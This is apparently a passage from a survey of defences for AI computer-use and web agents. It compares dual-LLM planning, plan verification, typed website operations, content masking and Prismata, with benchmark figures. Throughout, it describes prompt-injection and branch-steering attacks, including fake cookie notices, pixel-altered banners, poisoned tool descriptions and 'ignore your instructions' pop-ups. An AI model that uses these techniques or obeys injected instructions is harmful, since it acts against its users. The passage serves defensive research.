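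Counting several attempts is useful only if someone can tell which one worked. It also assumes that failed attempts do no harm, but five attempts at the kettle errand on a live account might order two or three kettles. Merging several plans before anything runs avoids this. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, had a planner write five candidate plans and combine them into one program with more fallbacks. The number of tasks completed at the first attempt rose from 78 to 105 out of 361.

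In a more even comparison, the same work gave protected and unprotected agents up to five attempts each. It tested COBRA, a successor to CaMeL-NOVA that adds checks on the agent's requests, on a version of OSWorld in which agents can also call some named tools. When the same model did both the planning and the reading, protection reduced the number of tasks Claude Sonnet 5 completed from 184 to 140, and Kimi K2.5 from 152 to 92, or to about 76% and 61% of their unprotected totals. The effect varied widely by application. Sonnet 5 fell from 35 to 14 of the 47 spreadsheet tasks but rose from 14 to 18 of the 23 code editor tasks, perhaps because the right steps in a spreadsheet depend more on what is already in it.

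Better planners may narrow this gap. On 60 tasks, Foerster and colleagues found that changing the quarantined vision model made little difference, as three very different models all reached 65 to 68% within five attempts. The choice of planner mattered much more. Of nine planners tested on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 and the weakest two solved 4 each. But stronger agents can also lose more performance by planning before they see the screen. In Zingrillo and colleagues' tests, adding a GPT-5 planner raised the completion rate by 8.6 percentage points for the small OpenCUA-7B agent but only 2.5 for the larger OpenCUA-32B. Long tasks like those in *OSWorld 2.0* are likely to be harder still, because the planner would have to anticipate information that arrives partway through.

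CaMeL-NOVA itself adds a modest amount of computation. Over 17 tasks, it used 1.88 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) as the unprotected agent. A version built on FIDES, a data-tracking system that calls the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many, with similar success within five attempts. CaMeL-NOVA with a second visual checker used 6.57 times as many. The 17 tasks cost $5.40 in API charges with CaMeL-NOVA, $76.07 with the FIDES version and $18.37 with the second checker, not counting UI-TARS, which ran locally. The protected runs allowed up to five attempts per task, so part of the increase may come from repeated attempts.

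### Branch steering

A planner that never sees the screen still depends on reports about it. Foerster and colleagues call the resulting weakness *branch steering*. An attacker changes what the quarantined model sees, the model returns a false value, and the interpreter follows a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation.

The advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can get clicked without any violation of control-flow integrity. Under the plan, the agent should find and click the accept button if a cookie notice is visible. The quarantined model reports a notice and gives the position of the false button, so the interpreter clicks on the advertisement while running the program exactly as written.

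Nearly every browser task has to deal with cookie notices, so the standing instructions for CaMeL-NOVA's planner include a routine for them. The routine makes the system more practical but also easier to steer, because an attacker who knows about it can predict that it will appear in the plan without knowing much about the user's task.

Foerster and colleagues tried two defences based on a second opinion:

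- **DOM consistency.** Another model compares the proposed click with the page's DOM. This exposed the false notice in a standard image advertisement, because the surrounding frame was labelled "Advertisement". Some advertising formats let the advertiser supply page code, and there the label disappeared and the DOM described a cookie notice.
- **Multi-modal consensus.** A model from a different developer also examines the screenshot and the first model's answer. It flagged the more advanced disguise in only 5 of 10 runs, and it stopped 3 of 17 ordinary tasks as suspected attacks. All three false alarms were among the eight browser tasks.

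Both checkers rely on evidence that the attacker partly controls. Stricter settings do not solve this, because real cookie notices look much like fake ones, so a checker that rejects more fake notices will also reject more real ones.

In a second kind of attack, Foerster and colleagues altered the pixels of a banner so that UI-TARS clicked a genuine link of the attacker's choosing elsewhere on the page and gave a plausible reason for doing so. The banner looked like noise, the DOM was normal, and the answer seemed to fit the request, so neither defence caught the attack. They demonstrated it on a single page and needed access to the model's internal calculations, which attackers have for open models like UI-TARS but not usually for commercial ones.

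Tracking where values came from does not automatically close the gap either. One of the small agents that Dongol analysed queries a quarantined model and then sends an outsider either 1 or 0, depending on the answer. The planner wrote both numbers, so both pass a CaMeL-style check. But an injected instruction can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, so the number sent reveals something about them. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to prevent this by also tagging values with the conditions that led to them, but the proofs cover only the normal mode. In a plan with 24 branches that depend on the screen, strict tagging would probably mark almost every later action as untrusted.

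Zingrillo and colleagues measured the problem with STEER-Bench, a set of tasks built around branch steering. With UI-TARS reading the screen, attacks succeeded in 94.4% of cases against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against the dual-LLM design, so separating the planner from the screen gave almost no protection on these tasks. A more robust screen-reading model might have done better, and the benchmark deliberately focuses on attacks that the design does not address.

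COBRA blocked all of STEER-Bench's attacks while keeping 97% of the dual-LLM agent's success on harmless tasks. Before the run starts, its planner attaches limits to every branch, such as which sites the agent may contact and which values it may submit, and software at the network boundary enforces them. If a branch allows a price of $40 and the outgoing request contains $80, the request fails, regardless of the quarantined model's output. But Zingrillo and colleagues created the benchmark to test COBRA's own components, so the perfect score is less informative than it would be on someone else's attacks. The method also works only if the value appears in the request. If the shop's checkout request contains only item numbers, COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where it could again pick up a false price from an advertisement.

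### What an attacker still cannot do

Control-flow integrity stops the best-known kinds of prompt injection. Zingrillo and colleagues ran all 51 prompt-injection cases from OS-Harm, a benchmark for computer-use agents, against the plain dual-LLM design. None succeeded, because the attacks required actions that were not in the plan.

Which attacks remain possible depends on the user's task. Foerster and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one false answer to a routine question to send the agent to a malicious site, or to lead it into a dead end so that the task fails. Stealing money is much harder. The user's task must already include a payment, the agent must be logged in at the right moment, and the attacker must corrupt at least two answers consistently, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that reads something private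 and later sends something out.

The kettle errand is an awkward case by this measure because its plan contains a purchase, and an attacker might get the agent to buy the wrong kettle. But the search text is fixed in the program and no step copies an email into a form, so the attacker has little chance of making the agent send the user's emails to a stranger.

The guarantee protects less when a plan uses clicks instead of named tools. A plan that never calls `delete_file` cannot delete a file through that tool. But if a corrupted answer puts a click in the wrong place, the agent can still delete an address even though the plan has no deletion step.

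A written plan also limits the agent's own overreach. The blind planner can't see during the run that the saved card has failed, so the agent can search the user's email for another card only if the plan already includes that fallback. A person or another program can find that fallback before the plan runs.

### Checking the plan before it runs

Few users will read 213 lines of code before ordering a kettle, so the plan has to be checked automatically. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to CaMeL, after the plan is written and before it runs.

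CaMeLoT first converts the program into a finite-state machine. Each point in the program becomes a state, and each possible next step becomes a transition. It labels each state with the tool the plan calls there, the tools it has already called, and whether each argument comes from a trusted source. A value derived from several others takes the label of the least trusted one. A model checker then examines every state the machine can reach for violations of the security policy.

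The rules use computation tree logic, in which **A** means "on every path", **G** means "at every point" and **F** means "eventually". A rule for the kettle errand might be

**AG**(place_order → price_checked)

In words, whichever branches the program takes, it never places an order without having checked the price. Rules can also require something to happen later. One of the examples in CaMeLoT is

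**AG**(create_ticket → **AF**(resolve_ticket ∨ escalate_ticket))

so a plan that opens a security incident must eventually resolve it or pass it on. CaMeL's ordinary policies look at one tool call at a time and cannot naturally express this.

If a plan breaks a rule, the model checker produces the sequence of steps that leads to the violation. CaMeLoT translates this sequence into plain language and sends it to the planner, which revises the plan until it passes or reaches the repair limit. No tool has run at this point, so there is nothing to undo.

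Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies fully in this form. The other six depend on facts available only during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file, so CaMeL's own checks have to stay in place. They also wrote seven unsafe plans for handling a security alert, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one. This was expected, because the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL was not built to express.

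On AgentDojo's 97 tasks with no attacker present, 22 plans failed under both CaMeL and CaMeLoT because they did not do what the user wanted. Of the other 75 plans, both systems allowed 42 and both blocked 17. CaMeLoT alone blocked seven, and CaMeL alone blocked nine. CaMeLoT therefore stopped 24 of the 75 harmless requests. Some of those tasks might have been recoverable with plan repair, which was almost entirely switched off in this test. CaMeLoT over-blocks partly because it treats a value as untrusted whenever it cannot establish the value's source in advance.

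Other evidence suggests that checking the plan is not enough without checks during the run. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) verified branching plans for customer-service and office tasks that use named tools. On 50 airline tasks, verification alone reduced rule violations only from 13 to 10 with one model and from 27 to 24 with another. Some plans never passed all the checks, and the model that carried them out could depart from them. Adding a monitor that checks every call eliminated violations across all 207 tasks in the study. CaMeL's interpreter follows the program literally, which prevents departures from the plan but doesn't fix plans that fail the checks. The monitor's result also covers only the rules that He and colleagues had written down. They spent a few hours on the rules for each set of tasks, and while auditing the results they found and corrected some that were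 wrong or missing.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT only on named tools. Applying it to clicks would raise at least three problems. The first is the size of the plans. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, warns that model checking becomes intractable as plans and their vocabulary grow, and a CaMeL-NOVA plan has about eight times as many tool calls as an AgentDojo plan.

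CaMeLoT also ignores the conditions on branches and loops and treats either outcome as possible. CaMeL-NOVA plans often try several descriptions of a button in a loop and use a variable to stop after the first successful click. CaMeLoT would treat such a loop as if it might click on every pass, so a rule against ordering twice would reject a plan that orders only once.

Clicks are the hardest problem because their coordinates come from a quarantined model, so CaMeLoT would mark them as untrusted. A rule against clicking at untrusted coordinates would reject almost every plan, but without such a rule a false position would go unnoticed. The planner attaches a description to each click, such as "Add the kettle to the cart", and a checker could use these descriptions to confirm that the steps are in the right order. However, the description only gives the planned action, and the actual effect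 depends on what is under the pointer at the time of the click.

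## Replacing clicks with typed website operations

Because clicks are difficult to check in advance, an agent can instead call an operation such as `search_hotel(destination, dates)`, which runs previously tested code to carry out the steps on the website. The operation is "typed" because it accepts and returns values of declared kinds, such as a date or a price.

### One booking in both forms

Suppose a user wants the cheapest hotel in Lisbon from 12 to 15 May with a rating of at least 8, and tells the agent to book it if it costs no more than $400. With clicks, the search alone might look like this:

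```
click(412, 230)     # destination field
type("Lisbon")
click(418, 287)     # first suggestion
click(655, 230)     # date field
click(890, 301)     # next month
click(702, 398)     # 12 May
click(822, 398)     # 15 May
click(1015, 230)    # Search
```

The agent still has to read the results, open a hotel and fill in the booking form, with a new screenshot before most steps. With typed operations, the whole task fits in a short program:

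```python
hotels = search_hotel("Lisbon", check_in="2027-05-12", check_out="2027-05-15")
good = [h for h in hotels if h.rating >= 8 and h.total_price <= 400]
if good:
    cheapest = min(good, key=lambda h: h.total_price)
    book_hotel(cheapest.id, max_total=400)
else:
    report("No suitable hotel")
```

The rating and the price limit are now ordinary comparisons, so the agent can't forget them halfway through.

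*Web Verbs* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a web-wide collection of such functions, called verbs. If a site has a suitable API (an interface through which other programs can use it), a developer can write the verb to call that API. Otherwise, the verb runs a fixed script that operates the site's pages in a browser. The agent makes the same call in either case.

Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, attach a four-part contract to every operation. For the hotel task, it could look like this:

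| Part | For `book_hotel` | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Takes a hotel identifier and a maximum total, returns a confirmation number | The program supplies a number as the maximum |
| Preconditions | The user is signed in and a search has found a free room | The program searches before it books |
| Effects | Makes one booking and charges the saved card | A request for information alone contains no booking call |
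| Errors | Room gone, price above the maximum, login expired | The program handles each of these |

A plan checker like CaMeLoT would be much easier to apply to typed operations than to clicks, because a rule about `book_hotel` concerns the booking itself rather than a description attached to a pair of coordinates.

But types constrain only the form of a value, so they don't guarantee that it is true. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) point out in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that a field declared as a string could hold either a price or a stranger's prose. Names can be ambiguous too. W3C's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* gives the example of a shop tool called `finalizeCart`, which might show the cart or buy what is in it. The effects part of the contract should make clear which of these the tool does, if the contract's author was careful.

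### Why typed calls need a fixed program

The early case for new interfaces was largely about efficiency. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) argued that agents struggle because developers design web pages for people. For example, a page's DOM can exceed a million tokens, and at that size a 20-step task with GPT-4.1 would cost about $40. The paper called for a standard interface with higher-level actions that work the same way on every site, and deliberately offered no prototype. It also warned against simply giving agents the APIs that sites use internally, because an agent with a powerful API key could bypass the password prompts and two-factor checks that protect an ordinary session.

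Piet and colleagues add a security argument that depends on more than typed operations. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a product's reviews. The agent calls `get_reviews`, reads a review containing an instruction to buy the product, and calls `add_to_cart`. Both calls are valid and work as documented, but the user never asked to buy anything. The agent is still vulnerable because the model chooses its next call after reading the reviews.

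They therefore want web agents to write the whole program before reading any untrusted content, as CaMeL-NOVA does. Typed operations strengthen that design at its weakest point, the choice of where to click. With an operation such as `add_to_cart`, trusted code determines the target, so no model chooses coordinates during the run. The program also doesn't need branches to handle cookie notices or half-loaded pages.

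### How many tasks allow it

Piet and colleagues estimated how often an agent could plan this way by classifying the tasks in WebArena. For each task, annotators judged whether someone could write the program in advance from the user's request and the interface's documentation, assuming the site had a complete and trusted interface. One annotator labelled each site's tasks, and then all six reviewed the labels together until they agreed.

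| Category | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe: ordinary code can do everything | Add the best headphones under $200 to the cart | 699 (81%) |
| Safe with influence: the steps are fixed, but a quarantined model interprets some text | Delete negative reviews | 161 (19%) |
| Replanning needed: the steps come from content found on the way | Complete every action item in my emails | 0 |

The total of 860 is higher than the 812 tasks that *WebArena Verified* counts in the same benchmark, probably because tasks that span two sites appear under both. On GitLab, 91% of the tasks need no model during the run, compared with two of the 23 Wikipedia tasks.

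"Safe" here means safe from hijacking. In the middle category, an attacker can still word a review so that the quarantined model misjudges it and the program deletes the wrong review.

The zero in the last row would probably not hold for a sample of real office work. WebArena consists of self-contained requests with outcomes that a script can check, so its designers had little reason to include requests like "do whatever Julia's email asks". The annotators also didn't run an agent, so the figures don't measure whether a model could write these programs correctly. A program can also fail where a step-by-step agent would recover. If the user types "furnture", the program may search for exactly that and report no results, while an agent that sees the empty page would try again with the right spelling.

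The most important assumption is that the interface is complete. WebArena's forum software, Postmill, has only 16 API operations, which are enough for 33% of its 129 tasks. Piet and colleagues conclude that the obstacle on these tasks is missing interfaces rather than a need to replan.

### What happened when researchers built it

Chow and colleagues, from the same Berkeley group, built such an agent, Baya. They wrote the interfaces for four WebArena sites by hand, combining existing API operations with browser scripts for actions the APIs didn't cover. A coding model writes a Python program and tests it against simulated responses, without network access. A separate process then runs the program on the live site.

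If the run fails, the model receives its old program and an error message, and can revise the program up to three times. Because an error message could carry an injection, it may report, for example, that the field `quantity` is missing, but it must never include content from the site.

Baya was compared with two agents that choose each action after reading the latest result. One could only use the browser, while the other could also call the same APIs as Baya. For each test, the table gives the average across three models. The figures that exclude the forum were calculated from the results for the separate sites.

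| | Browser only | Browser and APIs | Baya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, four sites | 55.1% | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| Tasks completed, without the forum | 57.8% | 72.4% | 76.2% |
| Attacks the agent began to follow | 25.5% | 16.2% | 0% |
| Cost per task | $0.16 | $0.34 | $0.70 |
| Time per task | 60 s | 87 s | 327 s |

Most of Baya's 11-point lead over the agent with APIs comes from the forum. On the other three sites, the lead shrinks to about four points, and with two of the three models Baya completed fewer tasks there than the agent with APIs. Some tasks are easier with a mouse. To reorder an item, a person opens the order history and clicks "Reorder", while a program has to find the customer and the order, build a new cart, and supply the shipping and billing details. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because Baya's models worked inside full coding tools and could revise a failed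 program, while the others were limited to 30 steps.

Still, fixing the program in advance did not reduce overall performance here, whereas CaMeL-NOVA and COBRA lost a substantial share of tasks on OSWorld. The most likely reason is the hand-built interfaces, which mean the planner doesn't have to predict what the screen will look like.

The 25.5% and 16.2% figures come from WASP attacks and count agents that started to follow the injected text, whether or not the attack succeeded. Attackers reached their goal in only one of the twelve combinations of unprotected agent, model and site, and there in 5.6% of cases. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the unprotected agent with APIs never began to follow an injection. It also completed 91.7% of the harmless forum tasks in that test, against 61.1% for Baya. For a model that already resists these attacks, the fixed program added a guarantee but no measured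 protection, and it reduced the number of tasks completed.

Baya guarantees only against added steps, so it does not prevent a seller from tricking the agent into buying a counterfeit. In practice, only 11 of 627 programs passed website content to a model during the run, so most gave attackers little opportunity to manipulate a model through text. About one in six instead used approximate text matching, which can make mistakes but cannot follow instructions in the text.

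Jiang and colleagues' tests give stronger evidence on speed than on success. They wrote verbs for 13 well-known sites, and a coding assistant using these verbs completed every task in their own 100-task benchmark. On ten simpler tasks, one click-based agent completed five and another completed six, taking 2.7 to 8.3 times as long as the assistant on those they finished. The click-based agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is far behind current models, so the gap in success is probably smaller today. The times exclude the work of writing the verbs.

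Code can help even when there is no attacker. One task was to rank hotels by their total distance to several museums. The verb-based program used a loop to measure the distance from each hotel to each museum. A click-based agent instead entered the museums as stops on a single route and ranked the hotels incorrectly.

### Who builds, maintains and vouches for the interface

Even good documentation leaves a lot of work. GitLab has 1,028 API operations, but some actions can only be done through its web pages. The documentation for WebArena's shop lists a product's options as optional, but adding clothes to the cart fails without a size. Chow and colleagues had to find such gaps by inspection, and the costs in the table don't include this work.

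Automation can reduce it. *WALT*, a system that learns tools by exploring sites, produced 252 tools for 139 real websites and raised the success rate by 20.5% over an agent without tools. It produced an average of fewer than two tools per site, far from the complete interface that Piet and colleagues assume.

Having a model write these functions also reintroduces prompt injection at an earlier stage. If a model explores a live shop to write `get_reviews`, it reads the shop's reviews, and a malicious review could lead it to add a hidden request that sends data elsewhere. Every later task that calls the function would then run the compromised code, however carefully the agent planned. Piet and colleagues suggest working from the site's source code or from test accounts with known content, checking each function's requests against its declared effects, and having people review the result. They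 consider doing this across many sites and after every update an open problem.

Browser scripts also break when a site changes. Jiang and colleagues' script for Google Maps finds parts of the page by opaque labels such as `Fk3sm`, which Google could change in any redesign. They propose a new HTML attribute whose value site owners would promise to keep stable.

Site owners are best placed to do all this, and some have started. WebMCP is a proposed web standard that lets a page declare typed tools to the browser, and Google Chrome (2026) offers it to developers as a trial. In a demonstration, Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* replaces a booking form of more than 40 DOM elements with three tools. One of them, `bookSlot`, requires a date, a time, a name and an email address.

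According to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, Shopify put ten such tools on every storefront that uses its Liquid system in August 2026, and ChatGPT's desktop browser can call them. A single platform can therefore add tools to many shops at once. But Shopify's `proceed_to_checkout` only opens the checkout page, so somebody still has to press the final button in the kettle errand.

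The technology is also unsettled. *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents* (Nabors, 2026) describes WebMCP as a draft outside the formal standards track whose programming interface changed several times in 2026. Sites that adopted it early have had to keep up with those changes.

WebMCP doesn't currently provide the protection Piet and colleagues have in mind. An agent has to visit a page to discover its tools, and it can then choose each call after reading the last result, just as a clicking agent does. Platforms could partly fix this by publishing a fixed catalogue of tools, which a planner could read before the agent opens any shop.

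Attackers can also exploit the tool descriptions, because the model reads them too. Piet and colleagues assume the site's owner is honest, but an agent on the open web will also visit dishonest sites. Search Engine Journal quotes a warning from Chrome that a tool's name, parameters or description can contain hidden instructions. Even on an honest site, a third-party script may tamper with the tools, and *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) concludes that designers should treat the set of tools as a security boundary. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) has the browser label each tool with its origin so that the model doesn't have to judge where it came from, though the label can't establish that the tool works as described.

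### Desktop programs and sites without an interface

Typed operations are easier to build for websites than for desktop programs, because most of what a user does on a site already becomes a request to a server, which a developer can wrap in a typed operation. Piet and colleagues note that desktop programs with good APIs can benefit in the same way. In programs without them, which may offer only windows and menus, the agent still has to click.

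Existing products therefore combine the two. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT’s Browser*, ChatGPT uses a site's tools where they exist and clicks and types where they don't. The agent can then still use sites without tools, but if it switches to clicking without telling the user, the original weakness returns. An attacker who can make a typed operation fail could trigger that switch. Piet and colleagues recommend that the agent stop and report the problem, or write a new program using only an error code and the user's clarification. If it must continue step by step, it should first ask the user, then either use only read-only operations or request approval for every change.

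An agent is not acting as a computer-use agent when it books a hotel through an API, because it neither looks at a screen nor clicks. The label fits only loosely even when an operation runs a browser script, since fixed code decides where to click. Baya's results therefore support avoiding computer use on prepared sites, but they provide little evidence about how to make it safe elsewhere. The kettle errand may not need a computer-use agent at a shop with a complete interface, but at a small shop without one, the user has to choose between an agent that clicks and doing the errand by hand.

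## Hiding untrusted parts of a page from the agent

An agent that clicks has to see where the buttons are, and on most pages that means also reading what strangers have posted. Keeping the planner away from the page avoids this, but a planner that works in advance has to guess what the screen will show, and typed operations exist only where somebody has built them.

Two designs from July 2026 change the page before the agent sees it. Untrusted Content Masking covers everything the site's owner cannot vouch for. Prismata works out which parts of the page the task needs, then removes or disables the rest. Both keep the ordinary observe-act loop, so the agent still chooses each click after seeing the result of the last one.

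### Placeholders and typed questions

The first step in masking is to label each part of the page as trusted or untrusted. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Kristina Nikolić and colleagues count content as untrusted if the page's owner cannot vouch for it, whichever server it came from. On the kettle page, the menus, the price and the shop's own description are trusted, while the reviews and advertisements are not.

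The owner marks each untrusted element in the DOM. When the page loads, a script replaces the contents of those elements with placeholders that have names like `review:3`. It also watches for untrusted elements that load later. The agent can still see the page's layout and what kind of content each placeholder covers. It can click a placeholder that covers a link or button, but this doesn't reveal the text.

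For the original kettle errand this may be all the agent needs, because the shop calculates the average star rating itself. But suppose the user adds, "and not one that leaks". The agent now has to find out what the reviews contain, so it sends a question like this:

```
element:      review:3
question:     "Does this reviewer report a leak?"
answer type:  yes or no
```

A quarantined model, as in the dual-LLM pattern, reads that one review and answers. Ordinary software checks that the answer has the right type, then passes it to the agent without the quarantined model's reasoning. Besides yes or no, the agent can ask for a whole number, a decimal, a date or a choice from a list.

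The questions also have limits. Numeric answers need a minimum and a maximum, a list can have at most ten options, and the agent can ask about each element at most five times per task. Without these limits, an agent might recover hidden text one letter at a time and read the instruction that the mask was meant to hide.

An instruction planted in review 3 may completely fool the quarantined model, but it can't reach the agent because the model can only answer "yes" or "no".

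### A valid answer can still be false

Suppose a rival seller posts a review that praises the kettle, so that it looks harmless to shoppers and moderators, but includes wording that makes the quarantined model report a leak. The software accepts the model's "yes" because it is a valid response. The agent then passes over a good kettle, even though nobody has given it a new instruction.

Each question goes to a fresh copy of the quarantined model that sees only one element, so the rival's review cannot affect the answers about other reviews. The harm from one false "yes" depends on how the agent uses the answers. It is not enough by itself to make the agent reject a kettle if the agent requires leak reports from three of ten reviewers, but it is enough if the agent acts on a single report. The rival could also simply lie about a leak, which masking is not designed to detect.

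False answers are more dangerous when the agent uses them to find something. For example, a GitLab user might ask the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". Project names are hidden from the agent because users choose them. The agent therefore goes down the list, has the quarantined model check whether each project is called "dotfiles", and stops at the first "yes". If an attacker's project name can make the quarantined model return a false "yes", the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project.

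Nikolić and colleagues found this weakness by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 search for attacks, assuming an attacker could dictate every answer. Most of the attacks it found only made the agent fail or repeat work. The only other security problem was that an attacker could make the agent add the wrong person to a project. The attacker would have to predict the task, register a username that begins like the right one, and use that username to deceive the quarantined model. The researchers suggest asking about all the candidates before acting and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering.

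### What masking costs

To measure the effect on ordinary tasks, Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a bank, a shop, a forum and an email service, and labelled every element. Each site had ten tasks. Half of the tasks, such as sorting products by name, needed only trusted content, and the other half, such as finding out how much money the user had sent to a particular person, needed masked content.

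Masking did not noticeably reduce the completion rate of any of the three agents (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) in either group. The median cost of a task was 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost without masking, and the increase was larger when the agent had to ask questions. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the page. The test conditions were favourable, though, because the same team designed the sites and the defence, and the labels were exact.

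GitLab was a harder test because it is real software with complicated pages. The researchers labelled it by hand and tested the agents on 41 kinds of tasks from WebArena. The agents still solved most of them but declared four kinds unsolvable. All four needed free text, such as a contributor's name or email address, which the quarantined model could not return.

As a fallback, the quarantined model can return text if the user reads and approves it first. With this option, the agents did as well as they had without masking, but user approval protects the agent only if the user notices problems in the text.

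The researchers also tested attacks on the GitLab agent, with twelve goals taken from WASP, such as deleting a project. They changed the user's task so that the agent had to read the malicious issue before it could choose a reply. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 17% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 8% with a defensive prompt, and none with masking.

The experiment had only twelve goals, so 17% is about two successes and 8% is one. That alone is weak evidence that masking beats a good prompt. The stronger argument for masking is that a typed answer cannot carry an instruction, and the 0% result suggests the software enforces this correctly. The test did not cover attacks that only make an answer false.

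### Judging each button by its path

Masking limits what the agent reads, but not what it can do. An agent ordering a kettle has no reason to reset the user's password, yet the reset button may be one click away. *Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts both what the agent reads and what actions it can take.

Prismata uses language models to decide which buttons a task needs, since this takes some judgement. But if a model read the whole page, an injection could cause it to allow the wrong button. Prismata avoids most of this risk by showing the model very little of the page at a time.

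The DOM is a tree, so every button has a single chain of elements leading to it from the top of the page. Villa and colleagues call this chain the button's *critical path*. On the kettle page, one path might be:

page → main content → product panel → purchase form → "Add to Cart"

The *action gate* gives a language model the user's task and one such path, and the model decides whether the task calls for that button. The reviews are elsewhere in the tree, so they cannot influence the decision about "Add to Cart" or the password button.

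However, some buttons are inside untrusted content. The path to a "Reply" button under a review might contain the reviewer's display name, and an attacker could put an injection in that name. For these cases, Prismata adds a procedure based on the Biba model, a set of rules from 1977 that stops less trusted information from affecting more trusted information.

The Biba-style parser works down the tree one level at a time:

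1. The model sees an element and the elements above it. Everything below or beside it stays hidden.
2. The model decides who supplied the element: the site's developer, a user, a hosted party such as a marketplace seller, or an external party such as an advertiser.
3. Software locks this label before revealing the next level. An element can never receive more trust than the one above it.
4. If the model finds a sign that untrusted content is coming, such as the heading "Customer reviews", everything below inherits the untrusted label without further questions.

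The parser can therefore classify the reviews before it reads any of them. A separate model, which sees only the user's task, decides which kinds of content the task needs. Prismata removes the other kinds and makes the remaining untrusted content read-only.

The action gate and the parser each assign a permission, and the lower one wins. For an element *e*, the rule is

permission(*e*) = min(gate(*e*), parser(*e*))

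With the levels "removed", "read-only" and "usable", the kettle page might come out like this:

| Button or link | Action gate | Parser | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add to Cart" | Usable | Usable | Usable |
| "Reset password" | Read-only | Usable | Read-only |
| "Reply" under a review, after an injection fools the gate | Usable | Read-only | Read-only |
| Link in an advertisement | Read-only | Removed | Removed |

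Fixed code then enforces the result by removing the identifiers the agent would need to click a read-only element and rejecting any attempt to use one.

An attacker can influence both decisions about a button only if the attacker's text is on that button's own path, with no earlier sign that the text is untrusted. Even then, the damage is limited to buttons on the same branch. A decision that an attacker cannot influence may still be wrong, because the model can misjudge what the task needs.

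### Prismata's tests and survey

Villa and colleagues tested Prismata on WebArena with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent. The attacks were pop-ups that resembled advertisements and were designed to send the agent to a malicious site. They offered a false shortcut, claimed the task was complete, or told the agent to ignore its instructions. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with the malicious content.

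| Test | Attack success, without → with Prismata | User's tasks completed, without → with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 29.9% → 26.6% |
| False shortcut | 63.9% → 2.1% | 11.2% → 24.4% |
| False completion message | 92.5% → 0% | 2.3% → 24.8% |
| "Ignore your instructions" | 100% → 0% | 0% → 19.9% |
| Average of the three attacks | 85.5% → 0.7% | 4.5% → 23.0% |

On 20 tasks, adaptive versions of the attacks succeeded 65 to 100% of the time without Prismata and never with it. When there was no attacker, Prismata reduced the completion rate by 3.3 percentage points, or about one in nine of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. A wrongly blocked button can cause this kind of loss, and the minimum rule makes such errors more likely because either mechanism can block a button by itself.

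Pop-up advertisements are probably the easiest case for this design, since few tasks need them and Prismata can remove them. An injection in a review that the agent has to read would better test the read-only rule. Villa and colleagues also ran attacks from WASP, but these succeeded in only one of 42 end-to-end runs without Prismata, so there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent.

Prismata's extra models raised the total model charges from $1.11 to $1.62 in matched runs of 20 tasks, even though it reused many earlier decisions about similar pages. Without that reuse, the runs would have cost another $2.92. The models that labelled the page also used more processing time than the agent.

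Whether Prismata works on other sites depends on how their pages are built. Villa and colleagues surveyed more than 1,500 popular sites to measure how often untrusted content appears on the path to a button. Their labelled sample had 5,664 pages, half from a public web archive and half from recorded browsing tasks. Language models identified 90,408 paths to untrusted content and looked for warning signs above that content.

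Only 1,086 of these paths, or 1.2%, led to something that an agent could click or fill in. Of those, 94 had no earlier sign that the content was untrusted, so Prismata's argument leaves about 0.1% of all the paths exposed. Most of the 94 were ordinary links. If links are harmless, only 15 cases remain, or 0.017% of all the paths.

The 0.1% figure is small partly because most untrusted content is plain text with no button. Where untrusted content led to a button or link, the warning sign was missing 8.7% of the time. The 0.017% figure also depends on the generous assumption that links to other sites are out of scope, whereas the pop-up tests count a click on a malicious link as a successful attack.

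### Who supplies the labels

Nikolić and colleagues mainly rely on the site's owner to identify the untrusted parts of a page, because the owner knows which parts display other people's content. This needn't be much work, since they covered all the untrusted regions on GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com with 15 to 30 rules per site.

Their guarantee assumes that the site's owner is honest. A dishonest shop could put an injection in its own product description and label it as trusted. The researchers argue that a malicious site is dangerous to visit anyway, and that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations. They suggest using masking on a list of trusted sites and less reliable defences elsewhere. Prismata also protects users only on benign sites, and Chow and colleagues make the same assumption for Baya. In the kettle errand, the agent would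 therefore lack this protection at an unfamiliar shop, even if that shop had the lowest price.

Some owners may already be willing to label content. Google (2026) advises developers who build WebMCP tools to add an `untrustedContentHint` if a tool returns text from users or outside sources. In companion guidance, Google (2026) tells agent builders to mention this hint in the model's instructions. However, the label only warns the model, which still receives the text.

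For pages whose owners are honest but add no labels, Nikolić and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the labels. They first removed the page's text, leaving only its structure, so that an injection in a review could not influence the labelling. The model then proposed rules and checked for anything it had missed. The table gives counts of element types, such as all comments with the same formatting, rather than individual comments. The last column is calculated from their results.

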